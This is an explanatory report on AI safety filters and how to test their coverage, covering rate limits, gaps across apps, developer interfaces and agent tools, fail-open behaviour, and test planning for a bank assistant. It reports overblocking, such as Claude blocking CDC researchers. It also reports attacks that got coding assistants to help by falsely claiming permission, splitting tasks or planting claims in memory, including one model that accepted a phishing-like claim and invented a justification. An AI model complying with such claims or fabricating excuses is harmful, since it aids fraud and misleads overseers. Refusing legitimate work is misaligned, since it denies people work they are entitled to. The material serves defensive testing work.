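A rate limit caps how many messages or flagged requests an account can send in a given time. At 20 attempts a day, 100 attempts take five days, which gives reviewers a chance to notice them. A limit on all messages also delays developers and researchers who have good reasons to send thousands of requests. Limiting only flagged requests avoids delaying most of them, but it doesn't stop someone from splitting a request into parts that the filter never flags.

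An operator can review stored traffic in batches, perhaps every night, to find accounts that request different parts of the same task. No user is waiting for the verdict, so the operator can use a slower, better model. But as with Claude's self-assessments, the verdict comes too late to withhold the answers.

Repetition also works against innocent users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and someone has 1,000 conversations a year. That person can expect one false flag a year. If false flags occur at random, the chance of at least three is

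1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8%.

A rule that suspends accounts at the third flag would therefore suspend about 80,000 of every million such users each year. If the operator resets the count every month, the figure falls to about 1,100, but a patient attacker's count also returns to zero every month.

But some people, such as toxicologists and crime novelists, will collect many more false flags than the average user. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, and a rule that counts flags would affect people like them most. Having a person review the conversations before a suspension would catch many of these mistakes, but it would cause delays and let strangers read private chats.

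All these methods require the operator to keep information about users, and Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". An operator could store only the scores and delete the text sooner, but reviewers could not then check whether an old flag was right, and a suspended user would find it harder to appeal.

The most intrusive step is to refer a user to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether it refers too many users or too few.

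Failing to report a user can also have serious consequences. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI says the conversations justified a suspension but did not meet its higher standard for contacting the police. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company, and the courts have not yet decided whether it is liable.

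In the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) discusses what the country's law would require in this case. An operator may face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it hands over conversations. It may also carry more responsibility if it actively looks for dangerous conversations than if it never looks. 정 recommends deciding in advance who can escalate a case and how to weigh the specificity of the threat, the identity of the target and how soon the attack might happen. 정 also recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of each decision.

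## Parts of a product that the filters do not cover

An account's record contains flags only from filters that ran. Suppose the film magazine tests its spoiler filter in the chat box on its website. It then adds a phone app, an interface that lets cinemas use the assistant on their own sites, and an agent that looks up showtimes and books tickets. If the engineers connected the filter only to the chat box, it misses every spoiler in the other three, however well it did in the tests.

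Up to three companies can add filters to such a product: the developer that trains the model, a cloud host such as Microsoft or Amazon that rents out access to it, and the deployer that builds the product. The magazine is a deployer, while OpenAI both develops and deploys the models behind ChatGPT. Gaps can appear when one company assumes that another is doing the filtering. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automatic reviewer for its actions, but OpenAI tells developers in *Guardrails and human review* that the applications they build on its interface don't inherit this reviewer.

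| Surface | Who can filter it | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | the company that runs the app | the app's protections don't extend to other routes |
| Developer interface | the model developer or cloud host, then the deployer | the deployer assumes that the app's filters are included |
| Older or fallback model | whoever decides which model answers | the tests covered a different model |
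| Retrieved documents and memory | the deployer | the filter checks only the newest message |
| Tool calls and results | the deployer, or the provider of a hosted tool | the checks are optional |
| Steps between agents | the deployer | the filters check only the first input and the last output |
| Accounts of minors | the company that runs the accounts | the system takes a child for an adult |

### The app and the developer interface

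Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, measured how much protection differs between a company's app and its developer interface. The three researchers, from McGill University in Canada, attacked both versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, plus the Meta AI app, which had no public developer interface at the time. They took the harms from a Canadian online safety bill, which covers terrorism, hatred and the bullying of children, among others. In each of 420 conversations, a language model played a determined user and pushed towards a harmful answer over up to 20 turns. Another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, with 60 attacks behind each percentage:

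| Product | Developer interface | Web app | Model behind the interface | Model behind the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | – | 5% | – | not disclosed |

Attacks succeeded much less often in ChatGPT's app than through its developer interface, but the two ran different models, and the researchers saw no filter block a conversation in the app. The lower rate could come from the app's protections, the model or both. A smaller model may also write less convincing harmful answers, which the judge would score lower. Against Claude, attacks succeeded once through the developer interface and four times in the app, a difference that could easily be chance. But all four successes in the app involved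 fake intimate images of real people, so that category deserves a closer look.

Meta AI had the lowest rate of the four apps because a filter stopped 87% of the conversations. However, the filter blocked the harmless opening messages, and the app often then locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues didn't measure how often the apps refused harmless requests, so overblocking may explain some of Meta AI's low rate. They also reached the developer interfaces through a broker, OpenRouter, which may have affected those results. Their brief contains no replies from the companies.

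A new model can change which harms a product stops. Partway through the audit, Google released a new version of Gemini Flash, so Steel and colleagues attacked both versions through the developer interface. Overall, attacks succeeded 58% of the time against the old version and 62% against the new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But successes on child self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while successes on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. An app that sometimes switches to an older or smaller model could therefore become weaker on one kind of harm while its overall attack success rate stays the same. A fallback model that answers flagged questions could have the same effect, so the operator should test it separately.

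A deployer can also gain or lose protection by changing cloud hosts, even if the model stays the same. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42 put the same model behind the filters of three hosts, with every filter at its strictest setting. The input filters caught 53%, 91% and 92% of 123 jailbreak prompts. The second host wrongly blocked 0.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and the third blocked 13.1%. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells AI security products, and it finished the tests in March 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to today's services.

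When a test goes badly, the company and the tester may disagree about which safeguards were active. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot about voting rules through its developer interface and gets many wrong answers. The company might reply that its app has safeguards that the interface lacks. The tester can check whether those safeguards account for the errors by asking the same questions in the app. If the app does as badly, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. If the app does better with the same model, the safeguards probably explain the difference, and a newspaper that builds a voting guide on the developer interface has to add them itself.

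### What four guardrail services leave out

Deployers can rent or download filters instead of building their own. Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and NVIDIA each document what their services don't check:

| Service | Not checked | Checked only if the deployer sets it up | Checked late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | audio models, agents built outside its agent service | agents' tool calls and tool results | answers, if the deployer chooses |
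| Bedrock (Amazon) | the model's reasoning | tool inputs and results | answers, if the deployer chooses |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | hosted tools and built-in ones, such as the command line | the deployer's own tools | requests, by default |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | whether a tool result is safe | whether tool calls and results are well formed | streamed answers, by default |

NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* shows the risk of trusting tool results. In its example, a lookup tool returns a violent phrase instead of a client's ID number. The input check passes the user's harmless question, and the assistant repeats the phrase in its answer. An output check blocks the answer. This protects the reader, but an agent can act on a tool result before it writes an answer. If someone planted instructions on a cinema's web page, the magazine's agent could book the wrong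 tickets and then report the booking in harmless words.

NeMo's newer, experimental tool checks wouldn't prevent this. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, they confirm that the agent has called an allowed tool with properly formatted inputs, and that each result belongs to an earlier call. They don't check whether the result's content is safe.

*Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, provides sample code that checks incoming messages, what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. But the code checks a tool input only if it is plain text, so it skips lists and nested data. In tool results, it checks only text. A developer who copies the code should extend it to every format that the tools use.

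Filters can also miss harmful text in documents and memory. Bedrock lets deployers check only the user's input and leave out system instructions, search results and the conversation history, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. Skipping the system instructions is reasonable because the deployer wrote them. Skipping search results is riskier because they may include web pages written by strangers. All four apps in the McGill audit have a memory feature, so harmful text from an earlier conversation could reach the model again in a new one. A filter that checks only the current message would miss it.

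The middle steps in a chain of agents are easy to overlook. OpenAI's toolkit runs input checks only on the first agent and output checks only on the last. If the magazine uses one agent to read the question, a second to search reviews and a third to write the answer, neither check covers the second agent, so the magazine would have to attach checks to its search tool. To save time, the toolkit by default runs the input check at the same time as the first agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools when the check blocks the request. The booking agent, for example, could already have paid for the tickets. The developer can avoid this by making the agent wait for the check to finish.

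Checking every step is possible, but it requires many more checks and raises more false alarms. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes an option that runs the input check before every model call and the output check after it. An agent that makes 20 calls then needs 40 checks instead of two. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless text and the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm rises from 2% to 33%. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that affects the outside world. For the magazine, that would mean checking every payment but not every search for showtimes.

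The services also differ in whether users can see text before the filter has checked it. Azure and Bedrock normally hold back each piece of an answer until the check is complete, but both offer a faster mode that shows the text immediately. Microsoft says the warning in Azure's fast mode can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. In 2023, Microsoft restricted this mode to approved customers because some harmful passages could get through, but now any customer can turn it on. Bedrock's fast mode can't mask personal information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

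When a deployer turns on streaming in NeMo Guardrails, users by default receive each 200-token piece (roughly 150 words) before the output check runs. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a setting that runs the check first. OpenAI's Guardrails library waits for all checks to finish unless the deployer turns on streaming, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*.

### When a filter fails

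A filter can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The software around it must then either let the text through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Azure fails open. If its filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the same status code as a normal one, but its filter results include an error message. A deployer whose software checks for that message, and not just the status code, can make its own product fail closed by withholding the answer, as long as it hasn't already started showing the text.

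OpenAI's Guardrails library also failed open by default in late 2025. If a check couldn't run, the library continued as if the check had found nothing. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode, although engineers usually use that term for a system that stops when something breaks. Developers who want the library to stop have to choose "fail-secure" mode. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out. The new tool checks in NVIDIA's NeMo also fail closed, and NeMo gives different messages for a policy block and an outage so that the deployer's software can determine when to retry.

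Suppose the magazine's filter misses 1% of spoilers and is unavailable for 0.5% of requests. If it fails open, the total miss rate is

0.5% + 99.5% × 1% ≈ 1.5%,

which is half as high again. If it fails closed, the miss rate doesn't rise, but five requests in every thousand end in an error message. The average also hides when the failures happen. If they come as one long outage, 0.5% of a year is about 44 hours, during which the assistant is either unprotected or offline. If they are timeouts, they probably affect long documents most, because those take longest to check.

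The better option depends on what could go wrong while the filter is down. A magazine might accept a few extra spoilers to keep its assistant running, but it shouldn't let an agent spend readers' money without a check. It could also compromise by switching to a simpler backup filter, or by keeping the chat open while it suspends bookings.

### Accounts of minors

Stricter filters for children work only if the company knows which users are children. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four companies verifies age at sign-up. OpenAI and Meta estimate it afterwards from signals such as how someone uses the account. Anthropic allows only adults on Claude and asks for proof of age if it detects signs that a user is younger. Google lets parents turn on Gemini for children under 13, with extra filters, but relies on the birthdate in the account. None of the companies has published error rates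 for its age estimates. If a system recognised 90% of teenagers and its teen filter caught 90% of the harmful content, the teen filter would stop only 81% of the harmful content teenagers encounter, and the rest would depend on the filters for adults.

CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots using accounts for two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They ran 18 scenarios about planning shootings, assassinations and bombings, and collected 720 responses. International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Perplexity helped in every test and Meta AI in 97% of them. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, and Google and OpenAI said their newer models had better safety features. Character.AI, whose chatbot encouraged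 violence in seven cases, said it tells users that all conversations are fictional.

The results are alarming, but they don't show whether the chatbots treated children differently from adults, because both accounts belonged to children. A tester would need to send the same messages from adult accounts to find out. The companies' replies are also hard to assess. The newer Gemini model in the McGill audit was no safer overall than the one it replaced, but Meta AI complied with only 5% of McGill's attacks a few months after the CCDH results came out. Meta's changes may partly explain that low rate, but the two tests used different requests and counted success differently.

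Apps can also respond to a child in distress by offering a crisis line, but this doesn't replace a filter. The chatbots in the McGill audit offered a crisis line in 49 of 84 conversations about child self-harm, but in three of those 49 they also produced the harmful content.

### Deliberate and accidental differences

Some differences in filtering between parts of a product are sensible. Microsoft lets approved customers turn Azure's content filters off. A company that uses a model to moderate hate speech may need this, because a hate speech filter would block the text the model has to judge. A developer interface can reasonably have fewer filters than a consumer app if the deployer knows its users and adds filters suited to them. Such a difference is justified if the deployer knows that the filter is missing and either the risk is lower or another control covers it.

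Other differences are mistakes, and the settings can make them hard to notice. In Azure, an agent's guardrail replaces the guardrail of the model it runs on. If a team sets a strict violence filter on the model and then gives the agent a looser guardrail that doesn't cover tools, the strict filter no longer applies to the agent, and nothing checks its tool calls for violence. Some of Azure's newer controls also have no effect on agents, even if the team adds them to the agent's guardrail.

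Microsoft's labels for the settings contradict its descriptions of them. It labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", but it describes Low as flagging content of low severity and above, and High as flagging only the most severe content. Low should therefore be the stricter setting, as Unit 42 found it usually is on cloud platforms. A customer who relies on the labels and picks High for safety may get the loosest filter.

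If a developer misspells the name of a tool check in NeMo Guardrails, the software falls back to its older engine, which runs none of the new tool checks, and records only a warning in its log. NVIDIA provides a setting that stops the program instead. Even when a check runs, it may not block what it finds. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, which test answers against logical rules, only report problems, according to AWS, so the deployer's own software has to act on them.

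A filter may fail to cover part of a product even when the deployer has set it up correctly. On the support forum Microsoft Q&A, a customer described a custom filter that worked in Azure's test window but not when an agent called the same model. The reply said that the customer's setup was probably fine, that the agent route might not be applying the filter, and that other users had reported much the same problem. A successful test in one window therefore doesn't show that the filter works on other routes.

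A simple way to find such gaps is to add a harmless made-up word to the filter's block list and send it through every surface, including uploaded files, saved memory and tool results. If the word gets through anywhere, the filter isn't running there or isn't receiving the text. The film magazine could spend a few minutes repeating this test after every update, but it would still need real spoilers to find out how well the filter recognises them.

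## Testing coverage against a risk profile

Adding a made-up word to the block list and sending it through a route shows whether the filter runs there. To measure how often the filter catches real harms, the operator has to choose which harms to test, on which routes and how many times. Suppose a bank's customer assistant answers questions, looks up balances and sets up payments. The possible harms range from a rude answer to an emptied account.

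The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which date from February 2025, have five steps. The institute is a government body and wrote them for developers of the most capable models, but the bank can follow them too:

1. State the requirements. The bank rewrites each rule against misuse as something its safeguards must prevent, and adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
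2. Plan the safeguards. These include filters, controls on who gets access at all (such as a login) and maintenance that keeps both working.
3. Document the evidence. The bank can use red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and outsiders should either gather the evidence or check it.
4. Plan reassessment, because new attacks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

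Companies that don't build models can find outside testers too. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms.

The first step works best when the requirement is exact. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the steps for a fictional developer and defines the attacker as a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The bank might write that its safeguards must prevent someone who knows a customer's name and date of birth, but not the password, from changing the phone number on the account. A tester can turn that sentence into test cases, which would be much harder with "prevent fraud".

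### Writing the risk profile

Each entry in a risk profile lists a harm, its severity, its likelihood, the users it affects and the people who might cause it. The bank can draw its entries from the law, past incidents and records of misuse.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this for chatbots at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They recommend basing definitions on law where possible, so that "hateful content", for example, refers to the characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects. They also recommend splitting a category only if its parts need different remedies, and having legal, product, technical and compliance staff check the list. What belongs on the list depends on context. For example, a maker of aircraft parts may not worry about hateful content, but a wrong technical answer could be dangerous.

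The bank can start from the 34 kinds of financial harm listed in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), including account takeover and unfair lending. It can cross out those that don't apply, such as commodity fraud, and add harms from its own complaints and fraud reports. Some entries will cover advice that is technically correct but outside the product's declared scope, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) counts as a risk. For the bank, that would include a sensible share tip from an assistant with no licence to give one.

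Before running any tests, the bank should check that every harm on the list has a filter category or another safeguard assigned to it. This check takes very little work and would have caught many of the gaps in the Bloomberg study. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents, similarly accepts a set of policies only when each risk in its collection matches at least one policy.

### What attackers do in practice

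Likelihood is the hardest part of the profile to estimate, but records of real misuse help. In August 2026, Cisco's Talos group published a study of AI chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs came from people using coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. It reports no sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks. Claims to own the target were among the most common, and some attackers described the work as a security competition or a paid search for bugs. Others split the work over several sessions, or saved a claim of permission in the assistant's memory so it would apply to later conversations.

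In one case, someone was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model flagged the messages as resembling phishing because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. The sender replied that the recipients were former users of the site. The model's next response treated this as true without evidence and included an invented reason why the files carried other companies' names.

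The bank should therefore begin with plainly worded requests, including some that make an unsupported claim, such as being the customer's son or working in the fraud department. The right verdict depends on what the bank can verify, such as a login or a power of attorney on file, and a claim typed into the chat shouldn't change it. The bank should also test saved memory separately.

Dimino and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They tested nine open models on 989 prompts about financial misconduct, and the models gave harmful detail in response to between 53% and 92% of the prompts, depending on the model. They conclude that models generally refuse openly harmful requests but struggle with ones that sound lawful or professional. They tested the models without a bank's filters, so the rates don't predict how a finished product would perform.

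The Talos study gives no counts, so "most of the time" can't be converted to a percentage in the risk profile. It covers only cybercrime, and only people careless enough to expose their logs. People who succeed with a plain claim also have no reason to try an encoding, so the absence of encodings in the logs doesn't show that filters would catch encoded requests. The bank should keep some tests of technical disguises and add more once the plain claims stop working.

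### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the bank's profile lists ten harms, and content can reach the assistant by six routes: typed English, typed Spanish, uploaded files and photos, long conversations, text the assistant retrieves, and phone calls. A coverage table has a row for each harm and a column for each route. Each of the 60 cells has its own miss rate.

If a filter misses a share p of harmful requests, and the tests are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is

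(1 − p)^n.

If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of finding no misses in 300 tests would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the bank runs 300 tests in a cell and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, if n tests find no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. Testing all 60 cells this way would take 18,000 tests.

One average for the whole table would need far fewer tests, but it can hide a disaster. Suppose the filter misses 2% of harmful requests in 59 cells and 80% in the last one, perhaps because nobody connected it to the phone line properly. The average is

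(59 × 2% + 80%) / 60 = 3.3%.

An attacker who finds the bad cell will get through four times out of five. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a GovTech testing service with 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an assistant could pass with 80 unsafe responses. If the bank spread those prompts evenly over its 60 cells, each cell would get about 27, and the assistant could fail every test in three cells and still pass. GovTech guards against this by investigating even one failure on the most serious matters, whatever the overall score.

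Very bad cells can be found with few tests. If a filter misses 80% of the requests in a cell, the chance that it catches ten in a row is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The bank can start with ten tests per cell, 600 in all, and repair the cells that obviously fail. Ten clean tests only rule out miss rates above about 26%, so the bank must then decide which cells to measure more closely.

### Spending tests where the risk is

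To compare cells, the bank needs a severity scale. Dimino and colleagues weight harmful answers at 1/3, 2/3 or 1 by severity, so three minor failures count as much as one grave failure. This improves on a plain success rate, which treats all failures alike, but the steps are too small for a bank, because few customers would consider three rude answers as bad as losing their savings. Suppose the bank uses weights of 1, 10 and 100 instead.

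The expected harm in a cell each month is

a × s × m,

where a is the number of harmful attempts, s is the severity and m is the miss rate. If the bank will tolerate at most B points of harm per cell, the highest acceptable miss rate is B / (a × s). With B set at 50 and some invented figures for attempts, three cells in the English column come out like this:

| Harm | Attempts a month | Severity | Highest acceptable miss rate | Clean tests needed |
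|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 50 | 100 | 1% | 300 |
| Advice on money laundering | 100 | 10 | 5% | 60 |
| Offensive language | 500 | 1 | 10% | 30 |

Offensive-language attempts are ten times as common as account-takeover attempts, but the bank can still accept a miss rate ten times as high for offensive language. If the filter missed 80% of attempts in each cell, the expected harm would be 400 points for offensive language and 4,000 for account takeover.

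The number of attempts is the weakest figure in this calculation. The bank counts attempts mainly from the filter's own flags, so a route on which the filter misses nearly everything will appear to have hardly any. Attackers can also move to whichever route works. For harms that involve a deliberate attacker, the bank should therefore apply the same limit to every route the attacker could plausibly use. It should also set a limit that no cell may exceed, however unlikely the harm seems, which in this example is 10%. The plan might then look like this, with the number of tests in each cell:

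| Harm | Severity | English text | Spanish text | Files and photos | Long conversations | Retrieved text | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing another customer's data | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Helping someone take over an account | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Making a payment the customer didn't authorise | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
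| Harmful replies to a customer in crisis | 100 | 300 | 300 | 30 | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| Advice on money laundering | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Help with loan fraud | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Scam messages in the bank's name | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Unlicensed investment advice | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Discrimination in lending | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
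| Offensive language | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

This plan takes 8,550 tests, less than half of the original 18,000. Someone who wants advice on money laundering has little reason to plant the request in a web page, so the cell for that combination gets only 30 tests. A planted instruction could easily trigger a payment, though, so the payment row gets 300 in every column.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. If there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10% with 30 prompts and about 1.5% with 200. These sample sizes are large enough for most of the lower half of the table, but too small for cells where a single miss could empty an account.

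A filter that meets the 1% limit can still fail a test that allows no misses. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it would miss at least one of 300 tests 78% of the time. To allow one miss at the same limit and confidence, the bank needs 473 tests. Even the best guard models in Waibl and colleagues' comparison missed about 5% of plainly harmful requests, so few filters would meet a 1% limit alone. The bank will usually have to meet it with the whole system, including the model's refusals, the login and a confirmation step before each payment.

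The 95% confidence also applies to only one cell at a time. If all 60 cells had a true miss rate of exactly 1%, about three of them would pass a 300-test check by luck. To be 95% confident about all 60 together, the bank would need about 706 tests with no misses in each cell, or more than 42,000 tests in total.

Nor do 300 prompts always amount to 300 independent tests. Goh and colleagues produced 33,600 prompts by applying attack templates to 1,600 basic ones, which makes 21 versions of each. If a filter recognises one version, it will probably recognise many of the others. When n prompts come in groups of m versions, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

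n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. With ten basic requests in 30 versions each and a correlation of 0.5, the bank's 300 prompts would be worth about 19, and a clean result would only put the miss rate below about 14%. The bank would do better to collect more basic requests than to reword the same few. They should also come from sources that the filter's developer didn't train on, since leave-one-dataset-out evaluation showed how much familiar sources inflate scores.

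### Paired tests and harmless controls

Comparing two columns of the table can mislead if one contains harder requests. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only one factor, as LinguaGuardBench did with language. The bank could type 300 requests for help with loan fraud and then upload the same 300 as photos.

Suppose the system catches 285 as text and 273 as photos, a gap of four percentage points. If the bank had used different requests on each route, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 5% of the time. With pairs, the bank can look at only the requests whose verdict changed. Suppose the system caught 14 only as text and 2 only as photos. If the route made no difference, these 16 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only 0.4% of the time. Pairing therefore gives much stronger evidence from the same number of tests.

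The bank also needs a control, a change that shouldn't affect the verdict. For the photo test, this could be the typed request with different spacing. To test the claims of permission that Talos found, the bank could send each request alone, then with an unsupported claim of permission, then with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the claim changes many more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence does, it is probably influencing the system even though the system can't verify it.

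Paired questions can also test fairness. Zhou recommends changing only a personal detail in a question, such as age, gender or ethnicity, and comparing the tone and completeness of the answers. The bank needs such pairs for lending questions because a discriminatory answer may look polite until someone compares it with the other one.

A paired test can also expose false alarms. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) cites the ToolRosetta experiment, which presented the same agent action as a code call and as a shell command. On one benchmark, four of the five specialised guards had false-positive rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher for the shell command, while guards built on frontier models stayed stable. An operator that tested only code calls would have underestimated how often those four guards flag harmless actions.

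Every row of the coverage table needs harmless queries as well as harmful ones. *LatentRiskBench* includes "benign matched twins", tasks that look like the risky ones but break no rule. For money laundering, a twin might be a customer's request to send several legitimate payments to a relative abroad. If the filter blocks the twin too, it is probably responding to the topic rather than the violation.

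Twins are much harder than ordinary queries, so their false-positive rate should be reported separately. The bank also needs ordinary queries, and more of them than harmful ones. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean queries per route, or 18,000 over the six routes. This is less work than it sounds, because the queries can be sampled from real traffic. Reviewers mainly need to read the ones the filter flags, plus a small sample of the rest to confirm that they were harmless.

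### Errors in the grading

The bank can test a filter alone by counting the flags, because it already knows which requests are harmful. Testing the whole assistant requires judging its answers, and when there are thousands, this is usually done by another language model. Goh and colleagues advise operators to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally by checking its judgments against human labels.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A grader that recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones will find 9 of the 10 and add about 20 false ones. The measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. If the bank has estimated both kinds of error from a sample that people have labelled, it can correct the result:

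true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f),

where r is the grader's recall and f is its false-positive rate. Here, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives back the true rate of 1%. The correction becomes unreliable when the measured rate is close to f, because a small error in f then makes a large difference.

A grader that misses harm is more dangerous, because it makes cells look safer than they are. If it recognises only 80% of harmful answers, 300 tests with no recorded failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.25% instead of 1%, and the bank would need about 375 such tests to bring the limit back to 1%.

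This adjustment assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the filter's, which may be wrong if the two are related. Moonshot, the open-source toolkit that accompanies IMDA's guide, uses Llama Guard 2 to grade one of its benchmarks because that model misses fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives the toolkit's developers considered. This choice is reasonable for most products, but if the bank's own filter is also a Llama Guard model, the grader may approve the same answers the filter missed. Dimino and colleagues used three judges from different developers and counted an answer as harmful only if at least two agreed. If each judge independently missed 10% of harmful answers, the majority vote would miss 2.8%.

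Graders also need the product's own rules. In an example from Goh and colleagues, a company doesn't want its refund chatbot to discuss self-harm at all. A general safety classifier would pass a kind and sensible answer about self-harm, but the company would count it as a failure.

### The whole system and each filter

The results of testing the whole assistant matter most for the decision to release it, because that is what customers use. IMDA calls testing the whole assistant output testing. It also recommends component testing, which either tests one part in isolation or removes it and measures what changes.

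The two kinds of component test can give different impressions of a filter. Suppose the assistant lets through 30 of 1,000 harmful requests without its filter and 10 with it. Tested alone, the filter misses 60 of the 1,000, or 6%. If its errors were independent of the model's, it would miss only about 2 of the 30 that the model lets through. It misses 10, so the filter and the model tend to fail on the same requests. The bank would learn this only by testing the assistant with the filter removed. It would also learn how much it relies on the model's own refusals, which could change when the developer updates the model.

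When testing agents, the bank should measure what the agent does as well as what the filter decides. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports both how often a malicious instruction passes the guardrail and how often the agent then carries it out. The second rate is typically lower because an agent can fail at the task. A bank's assistant might attempt a forbidden payment that the payment system rejects. The bank should still record this as a filter miss, though not as a loss, because another product that uses the same filter might have no later check.

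Some safeguards interfere with the test. If the bank locks an account after three flags, every later request from that account will fail, and the table will wrongly count those failures as successes for the filters. During the main evaluation, Clymer and colleagues' fictional developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a time penalty to their results. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

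### Deciding and testing again

IMDA advises setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. An operator may still loosen one afterwards for a good reason, such as a new safeguard later in the pipeline. For severe or illegal harms, the guide recommends "hard-gates", which the product must pass regardless of its other results. For example, it should have no failures on known test prompts for terrorism or self-harm. The bank should also decide in advance what happens when a cell fails. It could repair the filter, turn off photo uploads or pass those requests to staff.

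After a repair, the bank needs to test that cell with new prompts, because passing the old ones might only show that the repair works on those prompts. Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A cell with a true miss rate of 1% passes a 300-test check about 5% of the time, but if the bank changes nothing important and repeats the check five times with new prompts, the chance of at least one pass is about 22%. The written record should therefore include the failed attempts.

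Zhou proposes that the operator keep a fixed set of the most valuable tests and rerun it whenever the model, prompt templates, search system or document collection changes. The bank should also rerun it when the filter changes, given how much privacy coverage an operator would have lost by moving from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4. The fixed set shows what has become worse, and a smaller set of fresh prompts gives a fairer estimate of the current miss rate. Zhou recommends turning each new attack that red-teamers find into a repeatable test and adding it to the fixed set.

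### What a filled table cannot prove

If a cell shows no failures, that result applies only to requests like those in the test. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), researchers tested a set of rules for an agent on 22 actions they had constructed. The rules allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all 6 prohibited ones. They also allowed the other 2, which the researchers had built around a known blind spot, a rule that ignored part of what the agent was sending. Without those 2 actions, the test would have found no errors. According to the study, selected cases like these show how the rules behave on the tested actions but don't give an error rate for real use.

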